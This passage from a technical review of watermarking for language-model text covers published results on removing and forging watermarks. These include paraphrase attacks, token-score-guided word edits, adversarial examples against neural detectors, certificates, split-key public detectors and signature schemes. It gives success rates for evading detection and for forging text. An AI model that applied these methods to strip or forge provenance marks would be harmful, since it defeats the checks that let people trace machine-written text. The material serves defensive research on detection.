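In a stress test, Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum gave the attacker the provider's detector, including its key and encoder. With a small search budget, the attacker evaded detection on 70.2% of k-SemStamp texts and 29.6% of k-SwordStamp texts. With the largest budget, the attacker evaded detection on 85.4% of k-SwordStamp texts, but fewer than half of those rewrites kept 90% of the content. The attack therefore succeeded on 39.7% of k-SwordStamp texts, compared with 65.5% of k-SemStamp texts.

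Even with the key, the attacker often had to damage the content to escape detection. This is better evidence for the redesign than the 10.8% figure, because it doesn't depend on the attacker guessing how the provider's encoder works.

The 39.7% is still not an upper limit. The attack did not check the quality of its rewrites as it went, and one that rejected bad rewrites might succeed more often. The paraphraser was small by 2026 standards, and all the texts were English news continuations of a few hundred words at most. The redesign makes removal harder for the attacks in the study, but no theorem limits how far a faithful rewrite can move a vector.

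### Other embedding-based schemes from 2026

In *PASA*, Ai and He (2026) prove a guarantee for a watermark that groups tokens by meaning. Their theorem gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections when an attacker can change a text in any way that keeps it in the same semantic group. It doesn't cover paraphrases that change the group, even faithful ones. Their experiments used word replacement and DIPPER as attacks and watermarks based on individual tokens as baselines, so the results can't be compared with those for SwordStamp.

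*SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) tested its watermark alongside AliMark and all six schemes in the August study. The key gives a random direction. For each sentence, the software picks whichever of 64 candidates brings the running sum of sentence vectors closest to that direction. The detector measures how well the sum for the whole text aligns with it. Rearranging intact sentences doesn't change the score, because a sum doesn't depend on order.

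On news texts from three small models, SemField's two versions averaged 88% to 90% detection at a 1% false positive rate, across unaltered text and four paraphrasing attacks. The best rival on each model averaged 78% to 82%. The comparison is fair for fixed paraphrasers, but Gumma and colleagues did not report the August attack among their main tests. PMark's results show how much a ranking can change under an attack that targets the embeddings.

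They also prove a limit on how much inserting or deleting sentences can change the score, but the limit is loose. The key's direction vector has a length of about √768, or 27.7, and the vectors of 12 sentences add up to a length of at most 12. Even at that maximum, which gives the tightest limit, the limit for one inserted sentence is 2 × 27.7/12, or 4.6, about twice the detection threshold of 2.33.

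SemField's false positive rate is exact only when averaged over random keys. By the scheme's mathematics, the scores of two human texts under a random key have a correlation equal to the similarity of their total vectors. If that similarity is 0.8 and the provider's key flags one text, it is likely to flag the other. A provider that uses a single key would therefore have to measure the rate separately for each subject its users write about.

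## Neural detectors and adversarial examples

Detectors for sentence-level watermarks rely on a neural network, the encoder, to turn each sentence into a vector. Other detectors leave the whole decision to a network, which their designers hope will learn to recognise edited watermarks that a fixed formula such as the z-test would miss. But neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that defeated most of the image-classifier defences described earlier. Hardly anyone has tested a text watermark detector against an attacker who knows the network and searches for such inputs.

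### Where the network sits

Some trained classifiers, such as Google's for SynthID-Text, only weigh scores that a keyed function has already computed. An attacker without the key can't tell how changing a word will change those scores. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* combines the watermark score with detectors based on a text's style, including one built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. The combinations beat either kind of detector alone at most text lengths.

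*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the keyed test with a neural network. In its scheme, UPV, a small colouring network labels each candidate token green or red, using the candidate and the four tokens before it. The software then favours green tokens, as in other green-list schemes. A separate detection network takes in the whole text and classifies it as watermarked or not. Liu and colleagues trained this network on 10,000 random token sequences, each labelled by a z-test on its green tokens.

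The provider can publish the detection network and keep the colouring network secret, so anyone can check a text without learning how to forge the watermark. Liu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the colouring network from the published one, but did no better than guessing once the window was long enough. The two networks do share the layers that turn tokens into vectors, and without this sharing the detector's F1 score fell by 72 percentage points on average.

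*Adaptive Co-Serving LLM Watermarking on Modern Inference Engines* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes SWIFT, a watermark that uses a key to choose synonyms for words in finished sentences. Its detector is a RoBERTa network that takes both the text and the key as input. The detector flagged 99.2% to 99.7% of watermarked texts when given the right key and at most 1.9% when given a wrong one.

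Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking*, train a marking network and a detection network together. The marking network gives each likely next token a number between −1 and 1, and the software adds a multiple of this number to the token's logit. During training, a language model rewrites the watermarked text, and the detection network learns to distinguish the rewrite from unwatermarked text. Training adjusts both networks to reduce detection errors and to keep the watermarked text close in meaning to the model's ordinary output. Unlike a fixed random list, the marking network can therefore learn to favour words that tend to survive rewriting.

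### What learning gains and costs

On unaltered text, UPV's network can at best match the z-test it imitates, and it missed about 1.2 percentage points more of the watermarked texts. Its main advantages are that it is fast and doesn't need the key. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it took about 8 milliseconds to check a 500-token text on a graphics processor, compared with 118 for a green-list detector.

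Liu and colleagues also report that the network coped slightly better than the keyed test when GPT-3.5 rewrote the text, with an F1 score 1.5 points higher. The error rates behind that score, averaged over their six settings, are less encouraging:

| Detector | Watermarked texts missed after rewriting | Unwatermarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed z-test | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| UPV's network | 4.3% | 10.6% |

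The network caught more rewritten texts than the z-test but also flagged more unwatermarked ones, so the z-test might have caught as many rewritten texts with a lower threshold. Both detectors' false positive rates were too high for any provider to accept.

*A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence that learning helps. It compares a UPV-style detector trained on noisy text with Unigram at equal false positive rates. The trained detector caught more of the rewritten texts in 14 of 18 tests with DIPPER and GPT-3.5. Wong and colleagues report that their system did 37% to 39% better under paraphrasing than distortion-free schemes. But both comparisons change the watermark as well as the detector, so neither isolates the effect of the trained detector.

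A better formula can also improve detection without a trained detector. Liang and colleagues tested a green-list detector that weights each token in proportion to its entropy, since a token the model had to choose is no evidence of a watermark. This raised detection from 22% to 47% on text with typing errors.

False positives are harder to control when the detector is learned. Luan and colleagues ran UPV's detector on a million unwatermarked web texts, and it flagged 1,748, or 0.17%. That rate is low, but no theory predicted it, and it may differ for other kinds of text. Their own detector, which uses an exact binomial test, flagged six texts when they set its false positive rate to ten in a million. Feng and colleagues say they can't set their detector's false positive rate to a chosen value, and in their tests it ranged from zero to 5.4%.

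### What counts as an adversarial example

Let s(x) be the detector's score for a text x, τ the threshold, and A(x) the set of altered versions the attacker may use. An adversarial example for removal is a text x′ in A(x) for which

s(x) ≥ τ but s(x′) < τ.

The detector is robust at x if A(x) contains no such text. For forgery, the two inequalities are reversed.

For images, researchers usually let A(x) contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any such change, so a classifier that changes its label has made a mistake. Text has no equally convenient set. Luan and colleagues note that there is no agreed formal definition of a meaning-preserving change, so they measure robustness instead of trying to prove it.

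If A(x) contained every faithful rewording of x, a robust detector would have to flag every text with that content, including one by a person who had never seen x. Complete robustness to rewording is therefore possible only for a watermark in the content. For a watermark in word choice, researchers can ask only whether the detector finds any evidence that remains after rewording.

When a detector misses a reworded text, the rewording may have removed the pattern, so that no detector could have found it. But if the keyed formula still finds the pattern and the network doesn't, the network has failed. A removal rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

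UPV's detection network disagrees with the formula it imitates. Luan and colleagues used UPV's own colouring network to count the green tokens in their million unwatermarked texts. By this count, 7,920 texts scored above z = 4, where theory predicts about 32, and the detection network flagged only 1,437 of those 7,920. This shows that the detection network learned something other than the count. The figures are not error rates, because the researchers had not set the two rules to agree.

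Liu and colleagues found that their detector was nearly perfect for texts far from the threshold but much less accurate near it. Partial rewording moves watermarked texts towards the threshold, where the detector is least reliable.

### Why text differs from images

An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can change an image in tiny steps along the gradient, but a word can't change by a tiny amount. A neural text detector represents each token as a vector, and following the gradient may lead to a point that matches no token.

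Replacing one token with another is a large step in the detector's input space. In the detector that Feng and colleagues built, token vectors had an average length of 2.5, while the average distance between two of them was 3.2. Replacing a word with a random one therefore typically moves the input further than setting the word's vector to zero would. A gradient is accurate only for small steps, so it can help identify which words matter but can't reliably identify which replacement will work.

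An attacker also has to search among combinations of wordings. A text with three acceptable wordings at each of 50 places has 3⁵⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²³, and many of them read badly because words that are acceptable individually don't fit together. Checking grammar and meaning adds computation to every attempt.

None of this guarantees robustness. Several of the image defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke had left attackers without a usable gradient, but adversarial examples still existed. Discrete tokens are not an absolute barrier to gradients either. To train their system, Wong and colleagues passed gradients through generated text by treating each chosen word as a weighted mixture of words. Attackers can also do without gradients, as those who trained paraphrasers did.

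Attackers also have more freedom with text in one respect. They may replace every word as long as they preserve the content, whereas changes to an image must leave it looking almost the same.

### The evidence on text detectors

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from fixed edits and ordinary paraphrasers. Liang and colleagues tested UPV at a false positive rate of 1%, and its detection rate fell from 40% to 8% after DIPPER rewrote the texts, and to zero after typing errors. UPV thus kept a fifth of its original detection rate under DIPPER, while at the same setting green lists with a window kept about half of theirs and Unigram kept nearly 90%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the network relies on features of the text as a whole, which rewording disrupts. But UPV was already working badly on unaltered texts, catching only 40% of them when most rivals caught at least 98%, so the test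 is weak evidence of how a well-functioning network would respond.

UPV did better in the tests by Luan and colleagues, where it caught more than 85% of sufficiently long texts after synonym replacement. But when GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than DIPPER, paraphrased the texts, UPV's detection rate approached zero as the texts got longer. If any surplus of green tokens had remained, the detection rate of a detector that counts them would have risen with length. The detectors that used fixed formulas in the same test also failed to detect paraphrased text reliably, so the neural network was not the only problem.

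SWIFT's detector caught 97.7% of texts after synonym substitution, 61.3% after DIPPER and 26.4% after SIRA, the attack that rewrites suspicious passages. SIRA damaged the writing, and a judge preferred its version to the watermarked original only 14.5% of the time. Dang and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to the trained detector, but they did not compare that detector with a fixed detection formula on the same watermark.

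*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) trains language models to recognise watermarked text so that outsiders can check for a watermark. It too relies on fixed attacks, including synonym replacement, DIPPER and paraphrasing by GPT-5.1.

In these tests, the attacker had access to neither the network's weights nor its decisions. The exception for text is the August 2026 study of sentence-level watermarks, which gave an attacker the complete detector. That detector combined a neural encoder with a fixed rule for counting sentences, so the result doesn't show how well a network that makes the whole decision would resist attack.

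The gap matters most for UPV, because its detector is meant to be public. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to remove the watermark has no access to the detector "or similar models", since repeated trials would make removal easy. They do allow access when they test forgery. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that publishing the detector doesn't enable forgery, but not that it doesn't enable removal. They also call a watermark broken if a rewriting method can consistently remove it more than 90% of the time. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Luna appears to have broken UPV on longer texts without access to the detector.

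### An audio detector with exposed weights

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a more direct test in audio, with attacks on AudioSeal, a Meta watermark for speech. AudioSeal uses two jointly trained networks, one to add a faint signal to a recording and the other to detect it. It had withstood ordinary edits such as compression and added noise well, with an average AUROC of 0.97.

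The researchers then attacked 1,000 five-second clips, assuming three levels of knowledge about the detector. An attacker with the detector's weights raised the detection error by around 80% while keeping the sound quality high. Two attackers with less knowledge had to degrade the audio substantially to raise the error by 50%. One knew the design and training data but had to train a separate copy of the detector. The other knew nothing about the design and trained a classifier on more than 80,000 watermarked clips and about as many genuine ones.

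The substitute classifier separated watermarked from genuine speech perfectly, but changes that fooled it often did not fool the real detector. Two networks can evidently perform the same task but be vulnerable to different changes, which is a good reason to keep the detector's weights secret.

These figures don't carry over to text. An audio attacker can make a tiny change to every sample, so a gradient is much more useful there than in text. But the audio attacker had to keep the recording sounding the same and could not have someone else read out the speech in different words. Good results against ordinary edits did not predict how the detector would perform once its weights were exposed, and that finding does carry over to text.

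### Training on attacked text

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it, was the defence that held up best in the review of image classifiers. For text watermarks, researchers have mostly tried milder versions. Wong and colleagues train on rewrites from a language model that is instructed only to rewrite the text, not to fool the detector. Feng and colleagues add random noise to the word vectors and shuffle the word order. Training with shuffled text raised detection after one DIPPER setting from 70% to 77%, with false positives steady at about 3%. For a setting that also reordered the text, detection rose from 69% to 76%, but false positives rose from 1.4% to 3%.

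Full adversarial training would pit the detector against a paraphraser that improves along with it. This could teach the network to use evidence that rewording tends to leave intact, but it can't restore evidence that rewording has removed.

### What certificates cover

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a network's output for a particular input. Feng and colleagues obtain one by randomised smoothing. Their software makes many noisy copies of a text's vectors, runs the detector on each and takes the majority verdict. A small change to the text barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. The certified radius is

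R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the amount of noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the majority verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 15 and p = 0.91, R is about 20. Around 80% of their certified radii were larger than that.

Feng and colleagues translate a radius of 20 into about 44 random word replacements. Their average distance of 3.2 per word gives about 39, because n replacements move the text by about 3.2√n. An attacker who picks more distant words would need fewer. At a distance of 4 per word, near the top of the usual range, the guarantee ends after 25 replacements, or an eighth of a 200-token text. Zhao and colleagues' much simpler proof for Unigram, which involved no network or sampling, covered 15% of the tokens in the earlier example.

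More noise or better training can't raise this figure much. Two unrelated 200-token texts are about 3.2 × √200 = 45 apart. The certified region around a watermarked text can't overlap the one around a human text, because the detector would have to give any text in the overlap both labels. If the two regions are the same size, each radius is at most about 23, which corresponds to about 50 random replacements, or a quarter of the text.

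The certificate for word order is also narrow. In the paper's chosen setting, it covers only reorderings that move the words by at most 200 places in total. Swapping two neighbouring 20-token sentences moves 40 tokens by 20 places each, a total of 800. But the software shuffles blocks of 200 tokens before detection, so the detector probably tolerates more reordering than the theorem guarantees.

Other researchers have developed certificates for text classifiers in general. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) covers replacing up to a fixed share of the words with any other words. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths over masked words and synonyms, and also covers changes to a small number of words. *AdaptDel* (2025) covers insertions and deletions as well, up to a limit on the edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other.

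*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) bounds the same distance but computes its certificate in a single pass, without random sampling. It notes that certificates from smoothing hold only with high probability and apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original. In its comparison, smoothing by random deletion also made the classifier considerably less accurate on unaltered text.

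All these limits are measured in changes to words or vectors, so they don't extend to paraphrasing, for the same reason as the proofs for watermarks without networks. Rewording the ten-word sentence about a committee in the earlier example took eleven edits, while a certificate for a fifth of the words would cover only two.

### Secret weights and limited queries

Fernandez concludes from the audio tests that developers can publish their training code and announce that recordings carry a watermark, but should keep the detector's weights confidential. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's rule if the provider treats the weights as part of the key and can replace them after a leak. But retraining takes longer than generating a new key, and the new network may share weaknesses with the old one. Keeping the weights secret also rules out UPV's main benefit, a detector that anyone can run.

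A secret network can still leak information through its answers. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) notes that earlier attackers had to estimate the strength of the watermark signal, whereas a public detector gives them exact feedback. Limiting the number of queries, or returning only a yes or no, gives an attacker less information, but an attacker may get around a per-account limit by using several accounts.

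### Could a neural detector be robust?

There is most reason to expect a neural detector to resist adversarial examples when it is a classifier that weighs keyed scores. An attacker who has the classifier's weights but not the key can't calculate how a new word will change the classifier's input. The keyed function also changes unpredictably whenever the words in its window change, so the attacker has no gradient to follow from the verdict back to the text. Such a classifier could learn which scores to weight more heavily while the key continues to protect the watermark.

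A network that works directly on the text has much less protection, particularly if it is public. Its weights reveal how the verdict depends on the words, and discrete tokens make that information harder, but not impossible, to use. The record of image defences suggests that a determined attacker would succeed. So far, though, attackers have had little reason to try, because ordinary paraphrasing by a strong language model already defeats UPV and most fixed formulas. A robust neural detector would therefore have to find evidence that survives paraphrasing and also withstand attacks on the network itself.

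An experiment could test both by using one watermark and applying three detectors to the same texts: the fixed formula, a classifier that weighs keyed scores, and a network that works directly on the text. The researchers would set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on 100,000 human texts. About 100 of these texts would then score above each threshold, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value.

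Attackers with equal budgets would work at four levels of access: the published design only, a detector they trained themselves, the real weights without the key, and the weights and the key. An attack would count as successful only if the detector missed the text and human readers agreed that the attack had preserved the content. With 1,000 texts for each combination, a difference of five percentage points between two detectors would be just over two standard errors.

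For every faithful rewrite, the researchers would then compare the network's verdict with the formula's:

| Fixed formula | Network | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the text | Misses it | The attacker fooled the network |
| Misses it | Flags the text | The network found evidence that the formula missed |
| Misses it | Misses it | Neither found enough evidence |

If attackers with the network's real weights succeeded no more often than attackers with only the published design, and the network still caught texts that the formula missed, this would be good evidence of robustness. If access to the weights made attacks much more successful, as it did for audio, the network would be safe only while its weights stayed secret. The developers should also be able to retrain the network on the successful attacks before a new team tests it, since a detector trained to resist one team's methods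 may still fail against another's.

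## Hidden detectors and accessible detectors

Most tests of watermark removal assume that the attacker can't use the detector. Hiding the detector denies attackers feedback on their attempts, but it also prevents outsiders from using it to verify anything. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the summary to the model's provider. A court deciding whether a provider's model wrote an offensive text can't reasonably leave the test to that provider.

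Researchers had mostly assumed, without measuring it, that access to the detector would make attacks easy. Georgios Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured the effect in October 2026, in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*

### Four levels of access

An attacker may have one of four levels of access to a detector:

- **None.** The attacker edits the text blindly.
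- **Verdict.** The detector answers only whether the text carries the watermark.
- **P-value.** The detector also reports how unlikely the text's score would be without a watermark.
- **Token scores.** The detector reports how much each token contributes to the total.

Milis and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to answer 1,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with human answers. The watermarked answers averaged 360 tokens. For forgery, the attackers started from the 1,000 longest human answers, which averaged 220 tokens. All detectors had a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attackers either rephrased the whole text with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, or replaced up to 10% of the words with suggestions from RoBERTa.

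For Aaronson's scheme (Gumbel-max) with a single key, the attacks had these success rates:

| Attack | No access | Verdict | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Hiding the detector did little to stop rephrasing, which removed most of the watermarks without access to the detector. Hiding it mattered much more against forgery and removal by light editing, which almost never succeeded until the attacker had token scores.

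The researchers also tested Gumbel-max with two keys and green lists with one or two keys. Blind rephrasing removed these watermarks from 82% to 95% of texts, and rephrasing with a verdict removed them from 93% to 99%. Forgery succeeded on at most 1.1% of texts with a verdict, but forgery by rephrasing succeeded on 6% to 79% with token scores.

Attempts to forge a green-list watermark by editing words succeeded less than 2% of the time, even when the attacker had token scores, because each replaced token adds at most one to the green count. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a human answer of 220 tokens contains about 55 green tokens, and the detector flags it only at about 76. Replacing a tenth of the text changes about 22 tokens, so nearly every replacement would have to turn a red token green. Under Gumbel-max, a single token's score has no upper limit, so a few well-chosen words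 can raise the total much further.

These success rates don't include a test of quality. Milis and colleagues separately measured how much each attack changed the text. They used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through a language model's internal vectors. Some of the altered texts read badly. For example, in one forged answer, "There are different ways to resize a ring" became "There are different ways that resize a ring". A better language model would probably avoid such errors.

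### What a verdict or a p-value gives away

An attacker who can see the detector's verdict can learn when a text has changed enough to evade detection, but not which words carry the watermark. In the rephrasing test, the attacker could submit up to five versions, each reworded more freely than the last, and kept the first one that evaded detection. Some of the higher success rate comes from having five attempts instead of one. Because the attacker could stop early, the texts changed less. The average change across the four watermarks fell from 0.054 to 0.046, on a scale where 0 means no change.

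The same information is nearly useless for forgery. An ordinary human answer scores far below the threshold, so the verdict stays negative after almost any single change, and the attacker can't tell which changes help. An attacker could keep rewriting until a version passed by chance, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% this takes about 1,000 attempts on average. A provider could stop most such attempts by limiting queries.

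A p-value gives much more information. It falls steadily as the total score rises, so anyone who knows the formula can convert it back into the score. If a text scores 300 with a certain word and 297 without it, that word contributed about 3. In the middle of a text, the estimate is slightly noisy because removing a word also changes the scores of the next few tokens, whose windows included it. At the end of a text, the estimate is exact because no tokens follow the word. Milis and colleagues therefore treat access to p-values as nearly equivalent to access to token scores, though using p-values takes at least twice as many queries. They support this mathematically but report no separate success rates for p-values.

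A public detector could therefore return only a verdict. The provider could also make the answer random for texts very close to the threshold, a defence that other researchers have used to stop people copying machine-learning models. Milis and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues also propose publishing a detector for only part of the watermark, as a compromise. They build on TextSeal, Meta's version of Gumbel-max, which chooses at random between two keys for every token. The provider keeps one key private and releases a detector that anyone can use to test a text for the other. The provider itself tests for both keys together.

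The public detector is weaker than the provider's because it uses only half of the signal. On full answers, the public detector caught 91% of watermarked texts and the provider's caught 98.3%. On the first 100 tokens of each answer, they caught 25% and 58%, respectively.

The two halves also make some tampering visible. Each token has a score under both keys, and in an untouched text neither key should have an advantage. An attacker guided by the public detector changes the public score more than the private one. The provider therefore computes

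T = Σ (public score − private score),

with the sum taken over all tokens. A strongly negative T suggests removal, and a strongly positive T suggests forgery.

To decide whether T is unusually large, the provider's software flips the sign of each token's difference at random, adds up the differences again and repeats this 50,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random totals that are at least as extreme as the real one. If a text has ten tokens and the public score is higher for all of them, only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sign patterns gives a total as high as the real one, so the p-value is about 0.001.

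The provider first tests for the watermark with both keys. If it finds none, it tests for removal, and if it finds one, it tests for forgery. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both stages. The following results are for TextSeal, with each test set to a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Attack | Fools the public detector | Fools the two-key detector | Also passes the tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|
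| Removal by rephrasing, no access | 92.3% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Removal by rephrasing, token scores | 100% | 100% | 63.4% |
| Removal by editing 5% of words, no access | 17.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Removal by editing 5% of words, token scores | 91.5% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| Removal by editing 20% of words, no access | 62.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Removal by editing 20% of words, token scores | 99.9% | 99.2% | 2.9% |
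| Forgery by editing 10% of words, token scores | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| Forgery by editing 20% of words, token scores | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |

Token scores helped attackers remove the watermark when they changed only a few words. With heavier editing, the scores hindered removal because the attack left a large imbalance between the keys. Rephrasing the text without using the public detector worked better for removing the watermark completely.

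Splitting the key works well against an attacker who sees only a verdict. In one test, the attacker could change up to 40% of the words and stopped as soon as the public detector no longer flagged the text. The attack evaded the public detector on 99.1% of texts but the provider's detector on only 10.4%. The attacker could not tell that the watermark from the private half of the key was still strong enough to detect.

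Milis and colleagues obtained similar results when they split the keys of green lists and SynthID-Text, and when other small models wrote the answers.

### Attackers who expect the second test

The attackers in the table ignored the tampering test. An attacker who knows about it can try to move the public score far enough to change the provider's verdict, but not so far that the imbalance shows. To do this, the attacker needs p-values or token scores.

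Milis and colleagues tested such attackers and found that those who rephrased texts to remove the watermark got past both stages on up to 98.7% of texts. Attackers who forged the watermark by editing 20% of the words succeeded on 44.7%, compared with 18.8% for those who ignored the test. The paper describes the provider's risk from a public detector as "real but bounded", but the bound is loose for forgery with token scores, since nearly half of the forgeries passed every check the provider had.

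Attackers who saw only a verdict gained little from planning for the tampering test. When they could change up to 40% of the words, 68.4% of their removals got past both stages, compared with 75.3% for blind attackers who changed the full 40%. For the same amount of change, the attackers with a verdict did slightly better than the blind ones.

Even the blind attacks in these tests were weaker than they could have been, because the main rephrasing model came from the same Qwen family as the model that wrote the answers. When rephrasing without access to the detector, SmolLM3-3B removed the watermark from 98.5% of texts and Gemma-3-4B from 99.1%, although both changed the text more than Qwen did. The case for hiding a detector to prevent removal by paraphrasing is weak, because ordinary paraphrasing already works almost every time.

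### False alarms and the limits of a private check

A second test adds false alarms. The provider's detector may wrongly flag an unwatermarked text as watermarked, and if it doesn't, the tampering test may wrongly indicate that somebody removed a watermark. With each test set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one or the other wrongly flags about 0.2% of unwatermarked texts. Milis and colleagues measured a combined rate of 1.5% on 799 unwatermarked texts with each test set to 1%, slightly below the expected 2%. The sample was too small to check the 0.1% setting.

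Untouched watermarked text can be falsely reported as forged. At the 0.1% setting, this happened to 0.17% of 5,992 texts, or about ten texts compared with the six expected in theory. The difference could be due to chance.

The tampering test's effectiveness also varies by language. The researchers tried an attack that used token scores to change 20% of the words in answers to questions in 17 languages. On average, 20% of removals and 18% of forgeries got past both stages, but in Hindi, where the watermark was weakest, 64% of removals did. These figures are rough because no language had more than 72 texts.

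The largest limitation is that only the provider can run the tampering test. A forger who could see token scores fooled the public detector 99.3% of the time by changing 20% of the words, and a journalist using that detector has no protection against such a forger. The provider can later show that the private half is missing, but the journalist has to trust the provider's account, which a public detector was supposed to make unnecessary. This matters much less if the public detector gives only a verdict, because forgery then succeeds only by chance.

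### Surviving edits means surviving a "not"

Some forgeries don't require a detector. In piggybacking, an attacker takes a text the model wrote and changes its meaning. In the earlier example of a 200-token text with 80 green tokens, inserting "not" into one sentence lowers the z-score only from 4.9 to about 4.8, even if the pattern depends on three preceding tokens. The watermark then supports the false claim that the provider's model wrote the altered sentence.

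Every guarantee of edit robustness also covers edits that change a text's meaning. A detector that must flag a text after any change to 15% of its tokens must also flag versions that say the opposite of the original. The split-key test can't detect such edits if they are made without the public detector, because they weaken both halves equally.

Choosing a window length involves the same conflict, since watermarks with short windows survive editing better but are easier to learn from samples. Milis and colleagues tested attackers who learned from watermarked texts without using a detector. These attackers could forge the watermark on most human texts when the pattern depended on two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on three.

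An ordinary digital signature prevents piggybacking because any change to the signed text invalidates it, but this means that even correcting a typo would remove the watermark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, by Lin, Shahabi and Song, proposes signatures that tolerate a limited number of substitutions. The scheme divides the text into blocks and hides a signature of each block in the next one. The signature covers a special hash, a short summary of the block that lets the detector check whether a block is close to the signed original without having the original.

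They prove that nobody can feasibly produce a flagged text that is far from everything the model wrote for that person, with an exception for the last block. The secret-key version tolerates changes to a constant share of the bits in each block. In the public version, this share shrinks towards zero as blocks get longer. Neither guarantee covers insertions or deletions, which would misalign the text with the blocks. The work is theoretical and gives no practical text length.

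Changing "safe" to "unsafe" would still count as a small edit. Lin, Shahabi and Song accept that no single measure of closeness can determine who is responsible for an altered text. Their detector can recover the original passage, so a reader can compare the two versions.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* places a robust and a fragile watermark in the same text. If only the robust one remains, somebody has probably edited the text, but the result doesn't show whether they corrected the grammar or reversed a conclusion. Milis and colleagues tried a similar idea by giving their two keys windows of different lengths. This made ordinary rewriting easier to notice, but it weakened the main detector more than it improved the tampering test.

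### A signature hidden in the text

Fairoze and colleagues use cryptography to let people check a watermark without being able to write one. Their model first writes a short passage in the usual way. The software signs a hash of the passage with a private key, adds redundancy so that the signature can survive some errors, and masks the result so that it looks random. It then hides this string in the text that follows, one bit per block of tokens. For each block, the model generates alternatives until one hashes to the required bit. Anyone with the public key can read the bits and verify the signature.

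If each block has ℓ tokens and the encoded signature has n bits, one signed passage takes ℓ(1 + n) tokens. For example, a passage with three-token blocks and a 330-bit encoded signature takes 993 tokens.

The scheme has three proven properties. If every block has enough entropy, nobody without the public key can feasibly distinguish the text from the model's ordinary output. Nobody can feasibly make the detector accept a text unless it shares at least ℓ consecutive tokens with something the model wrote. The watermark also survives any editing that leaves 2ℓ(1 + n) consecutive tokens intact, which is 1,986 tokens in the example.

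The last guarantee holds when someone copies several pages from a long report, but not when they change a word in every paragraph. Fairoze and colleagues call this guarantee weak robustness and cite the impossibility theorem as a reason not to aim for a stronger one. A valid signature also doesn't show that the whole document came from the model, because anyone can paste a signed passage into their own text.

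Luan and colleagues tested the scheme while evaluating their own system, VOW. A signature took about 1,000 tokens, and the detector caught 97.4% of texts of that length. Both synonym replacement and paraphrasing destroyed the signature. The writing was also very poor, with a perplexity of 1,885 compared with 5.1 for unwatermarked text. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 1%. These results are consistent with the proof, which assumes that every block has enough entropy, but they suggest that ordinary text often has too little.

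*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a construction for images that aims to make the signature more robust by signing an embedding of the picture instead of its exact pixels. The detector checks that the signature is valid and that the picture's current embedding is close to the signed one. A forger would have to break the signature or find an unrelated picture with nearly the same embedding.

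The construction therefore needs an embedding that barely changes under permitted edits but nobody can reproduce with different content. The paper finds that such a watermark can exist in principle but will not be practical until embeddings become more robust. Adversarial examples are another reason for doubt.

### A public registry

In *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the provider signs a 32-bit identifier and publishes it in a registry instead of hiding a whole signature in the text. The software expands the identifier into 96 binary values. Each token the model writes counts as a vote on one of these values, and the software steers the model towards tokens whose votes are correct. The detector takes the majority vote for each value and compares the results with the signed records. A few wrong votes do little harm, so the watermark should tolerate more editing than a hidden signature.

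Their theorem bounds the probability of accepting an unwatermarked text. Apart from the chance of breaking the cryptography and a small allowance for bias in the votes, the bound is

R × e^(−2n(θ − 1/2)²),

where R is the number of records in the registry, n is the number of values recovered and θ is the share that must match. In the default setting θ is 0.5, so the exponent is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. With θ = 0.7 and all 96 values recovered, the bound is about 0.05% for one record but 46% for a registry of 1,000.

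Fu and colleagues' experiments used 30 prompts and texts of 500 to 3,000 tokens generated by Llama-3-8B. At the default length of 2,000 tokens, the detector accepted at least 96.7% of watermarked texts after each of eight kinds of editing, including cropping and random changes to 10% of the tokens. At 500 tokens, it accepted 80% of watermarked texts after random deletions. The experiments did not test paraphrasing.

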